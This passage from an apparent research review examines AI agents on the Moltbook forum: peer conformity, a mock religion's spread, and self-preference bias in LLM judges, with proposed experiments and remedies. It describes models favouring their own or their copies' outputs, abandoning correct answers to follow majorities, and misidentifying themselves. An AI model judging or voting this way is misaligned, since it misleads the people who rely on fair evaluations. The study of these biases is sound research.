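In the first test, they asked whether agents write more posts like those that had earned them votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and compared them with the agent's next ten posts. A program turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects lie close together. If *d* is the distance between the averages of two sets of posts, their measure is

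*NP* = [*d*(next, worst) − *d*(current, worst)] − [*d*(next, best) − *d*(current, best)]

Suppose an agent's best posts are about gardening and its worst are about tax. Its next ten posts lie 0.05 closer to the gardening posts than the current ten do, and 0.02 further from the tax posts. *NP* is then 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, and the agent's writing has moved towards the posts that won votes.

On Moltbook, *NP* was centred on zero. Its distribution looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts to remove any connection between votes and content. The result also held when they compared wording instead of meaning.

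In the second test, they asked whether an agent that comments on a post later writes more like that post. They compared the post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side. For a baseline, they made the same comparison using a random post from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The average change was again about zero, similar to the baseline.

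These results seriously challenge the idea that copies on Moltbook draw each other into shared doctrines, but they may have little to do with how agents respond to peers. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that until about 1 March, the checklist had no step telling agents to check their own posts for replies. The paper by Li and colleagues is dated 19 February, so many of the agents in it may never have looked at how their posts had done. The sources also disagree about whether agents could remember such feedback. Li and colleagues list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents without persistent memory between sessions.

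The tests could also miss a norm that doesn't affect what agents write about. If an agent that posts about gardening adopts the rule about naming sources, it will still post about gardening, and the distance between its posts' meanings may hardly change.

Feng and colleagues concluded the opposite about feedback, that social rewards pull agents away from their personas. For 9,214 agents, they found each agent's most upvoted post and compared the posts before and after it with the agent's stated persona. In 71.0 per cent of cases, the later posts matched the persona less well than the earlier ones. Average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

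The comparison has no control group, and agents may drift from their personas with or without upvotes. In a separate analysis, Feng and colleagues found that the average similarity between agents' output and their personas fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over their first seven days. Token-minting posts also flooded the site in February, with 356,389 on a single day. An agent that joined in would have moved away from its persona regardless of the votes it had received. Li and colleagues controlled for general drift by shuffling the scores, so their negative result deserves more weight here.

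Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after their most upvoted post. This was true mainly of agents with very high karma, for which about 60 per cent of posts came after it, and the share fell towards 35 per cent as karma declined. An agent whose most upvoted post happened to come early would have more posts after it even if votes had no effect.

Some agents object when others break a community's conventions. The token-minting posts spread into submolts devoted to other subjects, where Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them, 305 of which were complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforce norms, but they emphasise how rarely agents downvote, whereas Feng and colleagues looked at what agents wrote. The complaints resemble the scolding in the invented forum, but they needn't come from a norm that agents learned from each other. A model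 might well complain the first time it was shown a page full of automated spam.

### A religion within days

The best-known doctrine on Moltbook is Crustafarianism, a mock or sincere religion about memory and identity. Price and colleagues used a program to sort the first twelve days' posts by subject and found several groups of religious posts. One group's typical words included "holy completion", "infinite context" and "eternal prompt", adapted from the vocabulary of language models. Agents wrote sermons and testimonials and argued over doctrine.

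Price and colleagues tracked posts that contained any of 26 religious terms. These fell from 14.3 per cent of posts on 29 January to 3.52 per cent on 8 February. The share of comments containing such terms fell from 13.7 to 4.7 per cent. Meanwhile, posts about competitions and cryptocurrency increased.

The count is rough because words such as "faith" and "sacred" also appear in posts unrelated to Crustafarianism. There may also have been more religious posts in the second week than on the first days, even though their share fell, because the site went from 4 posts on 28 January to 7,899 on 2 February. Still, the doctrine didn't take over the forum, which it might have done if early leads had kept growing for as long as they do in the invented example.

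Votes among copies may be one reason the doctrine spread. A copy might have found another copy's sermon familiar and upvoted it, which might have brought the sermon more readers. But there are at least three other explanations. Owners could have told their agents to join in. Agents could have imitated what was already at the top of the page, whichever model had written it. Or copies could have shared a tendency to write this way, since a model that has read many sermons and is told it is an agent among agents may easily produce one about context windows. Price and colleagues say that public records aren't enough to distinguish human prompting from the agents' own activity.

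Researchers could test the first explanation by comparing how often copies of the model that wrote a sermon upvote it with how often other models do. If the rates were equal, copies favouring each other's writing would not explain the sermon's success.

### No record of the model or the voter

Nobody can make that comparison with the Moltbook data these studies use, because it requires knowing which model each agent runs on and who cast each vote, and the data include neither.

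Goyal and colleagues used a public collection of posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and say that it doesn't include the agents' models, prompts or degree of autonomy. Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets, including that one. Their list of what each dataset contributes includes the owners' X accounts, the dates agents first appeared and labels for harmful content, but doesn't mention the agents' underlying models. Di Ciocco and colleagues, whose data run to the end of July, also say that they generally don't know which models the agents use.

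Price and colleagues explain that Moltbook's public interface shows how many upvotes a post has but not who cast them. So even with a complete list of agents and their models, researchers couldn't measure how often copies of one model upvote each other's posts.

Comments are more promising because each has a named author. If we knew which model each agent ran on, we could check whether agents comment more often on posts by agents on the same model, though a comment may be a criticism or spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of the 108,490 profiles they collected, roughly 1,600, named a model. Of those, 89.0 per cent named Claude, which leaves fewer than 200 agents on all other models for comparison. The profiles may also be wrong, since models often misidentify themselves and an owner can switch an agent to another model without updating its profile.

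## How to measure the effect in an agent community, and how to reduce it

Researchers who build their own forum know which model every agent runs on and can log every vote, which Moltbook's public data don't allow. They can also run the same community again with one thing changed.

### Twelve versions of one forum

Suppose a test forum has 100 agents with different personas, all running on model A. Model A and model B each write a post that proposes the rule about naming sources. The researchers then vary three things:

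- The forum opens with A's post or with B's.
- Posts appear in their original wording, or a third model, C, rewords them.
- Posts have no model label, a true label or a false one.

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions. The wording and label settings also apply to everything the agents write later, since their replies contain cues too. In every version, each agent's instructions name its model, so the agent can tell which label is its own.

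The researchers record upvotes, citations and adoption separately. To measure adoption, they remove the forum from the agent's input after the run ends and ask the agent for advice. Someone who doesn't know which version the agent was in then checks whether the answer names a source.

The researchers also need to measure the shared prior, which is how much the agents would agree without the forum. Asking agents for their opinions before the run could make them stick to those opinions later. The researchers can instead start each agent twice, with the same persona and memory. One copy joins the forum, and the other sees only the bare rule and decides whether to upvote it.

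The opening posts by A and B should be equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two outside models score each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with this rule on 79.8 per cent of pairs, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close in quality. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human ratings.

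However, the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so two "equal" posts could easily differ in quality. Researchers should therefore use many pairs of posts so that these errors mostly cancel.

Yang and colleagues also excluded any judge that couldn't reliably pick the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart, because a judge that chooses at random looks unbiased. A forum experiment could include some obviously bad posts for the same reason. If the agents upvote those too, their votes contain little information, including about favour.

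### Splitting 45 per cent into four parts

Here are some invented results for the versions that open with A's post:

| What the agents saw | Agents that upvoted the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| The bare rule, alone | 30 |
| The forum, reworded posts, no labels | 40 |
| The forum, original wording, no labels | 42 |
| The forum, original wording, true labels | 45 |

The prior accounts for 30 of the 45 points. Peer influence, which includes both good arguments in the posts and conformity to the tally, adds 10. The original style adds 2 points and the labels add 3.

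Only the last 5 points, about a ninth of the total, are amplification, because the twin forum would also have peer influence and the prior. The version with reworded, unlabelled posts is the closest the researchers can get to that twin. They have to run that version as a whole community so that the 5 points include votes that followed an inflated tally.

The order of the steps affects the split between style and labels, but not the total. Suppose the researchers had added labels to the reworded posts first and the upvotes had risen from 40 to 44 per cent. Restoring the original wording would then have added only 1 point, so labels would get 4 points and style 1, instead of 3 and 2. This can happen if both cues give an agent the same information, so that the second adds little. The researchers could average the two orders, which gives 3.5 points for labels and 1.5 for style, but publishing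 all four percentages would be more informative.

The versions with false labels test whether the label causes the 3 points attributed to it. If it does, B's post should gain when labelled "A", and A's post should lose its advantage when labelled "B". The researchers should report A's and B's posts separately, because labels can also count against outsiders. A label might add 3 points to a copy's rule and take 6 from an outsider's, about the ratio Soffer and colleagues found.

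### What can spoil the test

Model C might make the posts worse by rewording them clumsily, and the 2 points for style would then partly reflect that. B's post can be used to check this, since its original wording should have no special appeal to agents on A. If B's post loses 1 point when reworded, a similar loss probably explains 1 of the 2 points for A's. C could also change too little. If it keeps A's order of arguments or A's habit of ending with a question, some of the cue remains and the 2 points are an underestimate.

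If 97 per cent of the agents would upvote a rule when they saw it alone, favouritism can barely raise the figure, so rules that about half the agents would support are more useful. So are arbitrary rules, such as ending each post with the number of sentences in it. Both models should write from the same outline. Otherwise, agents on A may prefer A's post because they agree with its reasons.

A less obvious mistake is to count 100 agents in one community as 100 independent results. They read each other, so one lucky early vote can influence all of them. If *N* is the total number of agents, *m* the number in each community and *ρ* the correlation between agents in the same community, then

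effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Suppose each version of the forum runs 20 times, for a total of 2,000 agents per version, and *ρ* is only 0.05. The effective number of agents is then 2,000 ÷ 5.95, or about 336. The standard error of the difference between two versions is about 3.8 points, which is far too large for the researchers to reliably detect a style effect of 2 points. They would need about 560 runs per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If every run ends in unanimity, *ρ* is 1 and each run counts as a single result, however many agents it has.

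A cheaper first step would be to show agents, one at a time, saved copies of a forum page that differ in writing style or labels. Because these agents can't influence each other, a few thousand per version would give a much more precise estimate than the same number interacting in a community. This would measure the direct effect of style and labels on a vote, but it would miss the extra votes a post gets from having a higher tally or a better position on the page.

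### Remedies and the links they break

An operator who found a large effect could try to break the chain from cue to norm at several places.

| Remedy | Link it breaks | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hide model names | A label reaches the reader | Style |
| Reword posts | A familiar style reaches the reader | Labels and shared opinions |
| Change how agents judge | The cue raises the rating | Whatever the change doesn't reach |
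| Collect votes before agents see their peers | Early votes bring later ones | Favour in the first vote |
| Count votes by model | Copies' extra votes push a post up | Favour in comments and citations |

None of them removes the shared prior, which was the largest part of the total in the example.

### Hiding names from agents

Hiding model names takes almost no effort, and the copies in the election experiments hardly clustered when names were hidden. In the cooperative games that Del Giudice and colleagues ran, groups that saw model names also used on average 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more tokens than groups that didn't. A forum doesn't have to reach a decision by a deadline, so hiding names may not save as much there.

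Replacing or supplementing the names with quality labels may not help. When Soffer and colleagues labelled peers as safety-aligned, the models conformed at a different rate overall but still favoured their own group and discounted the other.

If a forum hides authors altogether, readers can't check an author's record, notice that one account has proposed the same rule forty times, or give more weight to an expert. Choi and colleagues tested the effect on expert influence in debates on medical questions, where one agent had a doctor persona and another was a general assistant. Without attribution, agents adopted the doctor's answer 34.8 per cent of the time, down from 52.2, and the assistant's 42.9 per cent, down from 64.3. Both rates fell by a third, so the doctor lost no more influence than the assistant. But both were about 80 per cent accurate, so the test doesn't show what a forum would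 lose if some of its agents did know more.

Hiding model names also keeps readers from discounting votes that come from copies of one model. If 380 of a post's 400 upvotes came from such copies, a reader would see only the total. Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding the names from agents but letting the system that runs them keep a record for auditing. A forum that did this could publish how many of a post's votes came from a single model without naming the model, and could measure how often copies upvote each other.

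### Rewording posts

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether small wording changes reduce self-preference. Their judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer had a letter and a short explanation, and exactly one answer in each pair was correct. An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms.

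The table gives results, in per cent, for four of the nine judges. The first two columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, so a higher figure means less unearned self-preference.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | After the synonyms | Recognized its own answer | After the synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
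| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

An improvement of 3 to 7 points is large for a change of two words, though three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer most of the time. The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse, since thirty human annotators found no difference in quality in 2,500 comparisons of original and altered answers. The judges also reacted much more strongly to changes in their own answers than to changes in other models' answers.

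The table gives only limited support to Mahbub and Feng's explanation that the improvement comes from weaker self-recognition. Mistral improved most, although it rarely recognized its own answers to begin with. Substituting synonyms also makes a text less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it, so the result would fit Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity account equally well.

The remedy can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. Across all questions where exactly one answer was right, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five, became 2.8 points less accurate.

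Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Unearned self-preference rose. They argue that a judge that can't go by style picks the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own. The judge may also have done a poor job of paraphrasing arguments it disagreed with, which the human check on the synonyms wouldn't have caught.

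A further test swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct letter came with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong letter came with one written by the rival. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct letter. This suggests that they respond to their own writing even when it supports an answer they had rejected. But strong models may simply write more convincing explanations than their rivals.

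Some of the bias that the synonyms were meant to reduce may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their quality-matched baseline to this task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had no excess preference for their own wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout's measured bias fell from 35.3 points to 6.5. They didn't retest DeepSeek-V3, which had shown one of the clearest biases.

On a forum, an outside model could change two words in every post. This would take one short request per post, and few readers would notice. Full rewording would remove more of the style, but an agent playing a pirate would no longer sound like one, and the rewording model could introduce mistakes that readers would blame on the author. The rewording model should be one that none of the agents runs on, because otherwise every post would be in a style familiar to that model's copies.

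### Changing how an agent judges

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed the judge's activations instead of the text. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and had three outside models vote on which was better. They then looked for a direction in Llama's activations that separated its biased choices from its unbiased ones, and added that direction to the activations while Llama judged.

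The table shows the percentage of Llama's choices that changed when Llama wasn't told who had written the summaries. The averaged direction is the difference between average activations, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's work on recognition. The optimized direction comes from a search for the pattern that best produces the desired answer. For comparison, the last row shows the result of extra training on examples of preferred choices.

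| Method | Biased choices of its own summary | Deserved choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged direction | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimized direction | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Extra training | 49 | 11 | 8 |

A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the biased choices. Both directions corrected nearly all of them, but they also overturned many correct choices. Suppose Llama makes 100 choices, of which 20 are biased, 50 correctly favour its own summary and 30 correctly favour the rival's, so 80 are right. The optimized direction corrects about 19 choices and overturns about 39 correct ones, which leaves about 61 right. Extra training corrects about 10 and overturns about 8, which leaves about 82 right.

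These figures come from one small model and one task. Barzdukas and colleagues also didn't subtract a quality-matched baseline when they chose their examples of bias, so the directions may partly represent Llama's trouble with difficult comparisons. Even a perfect direction would be hard to use on a forum like Moltbook, because the operator can't see the activations of agents that run on their owners' machines or through a commercial service.

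Instructions are easier to change. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. A forum could add this step to the checklist agents follow before voting, but each vote would then take more text and cost the owners more. Telling agents to reason first is less dependable, because it weakens the effect of labels but has raised self-preference in some models.

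An operator would have to test any such instruction on each model separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for long answers varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's.

### Voting before seeing the others

A forum could hide a post's tally and comments from each agent until it has voted. Extra votes from copies then couldn't sway other voters through the tally. The forum would also have to order posts by time or at random while voting was open, so that those votes didn't bring a post more readers.

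Counting first answers would have kept all the correct answers that Soffer and colleagues' models abandoned to agree with a wrong majority. But first answers also include mistakes that discussion might have corrected. For example, an agent that votes for the rule on sources before reading the comments can't consider a comment that points out a serious problem with the rule.

The forum could reduce this loss by letting agents change their votes after they read the comments, and by publishing the vote totals from before and after. A large gap between the totals would show that agents had influenced each other, but not whether good arguments or conformity changed their votes. A preference for a familiar style would still affect the first total, because each agent reads the post before voting.

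### Counting votes by model

Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model shouldn't judge its own answers and that developers should use the majority vote of several judges, though they don't report how much a panel would reduce the bias. Applied strictly to a forum, the first rule would mean ignoring votes from copies of the model that wrote the post. With nine hundred copies and a hundred other agents, that would throw out nine tenths of the votes on most posts.

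A milder version would calculate the approval rate for each model and average the rates. Suppose 45 per cent of the nine hundred copies upvote a rule, and 30 per cent of the other hundred agents, which all run on a second model, do too. The ordinary approval rate is 43.5 per cent, while the average of the two models' rates is 37.5 per cent. Averaging by model also reduces the weight of the majority's shared prior, which none of the other remedies does.

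The two models may have different opinions about the rule, so the difference between them isn't a measure of favour. If model names are visible, the second model may also mark down a post because it comes from an outsider, so this remedy works best with hidden names.

It also gives each agent on the rarer model nine times the weight of a copy. An operator who wanted to promote a rule could register a few dozen accounts on an unusual model, or claim to have done so. The forum would need a reliable way to check which model an account runs on. Asking the agent isn't reliable, because models often misidentify themselves.
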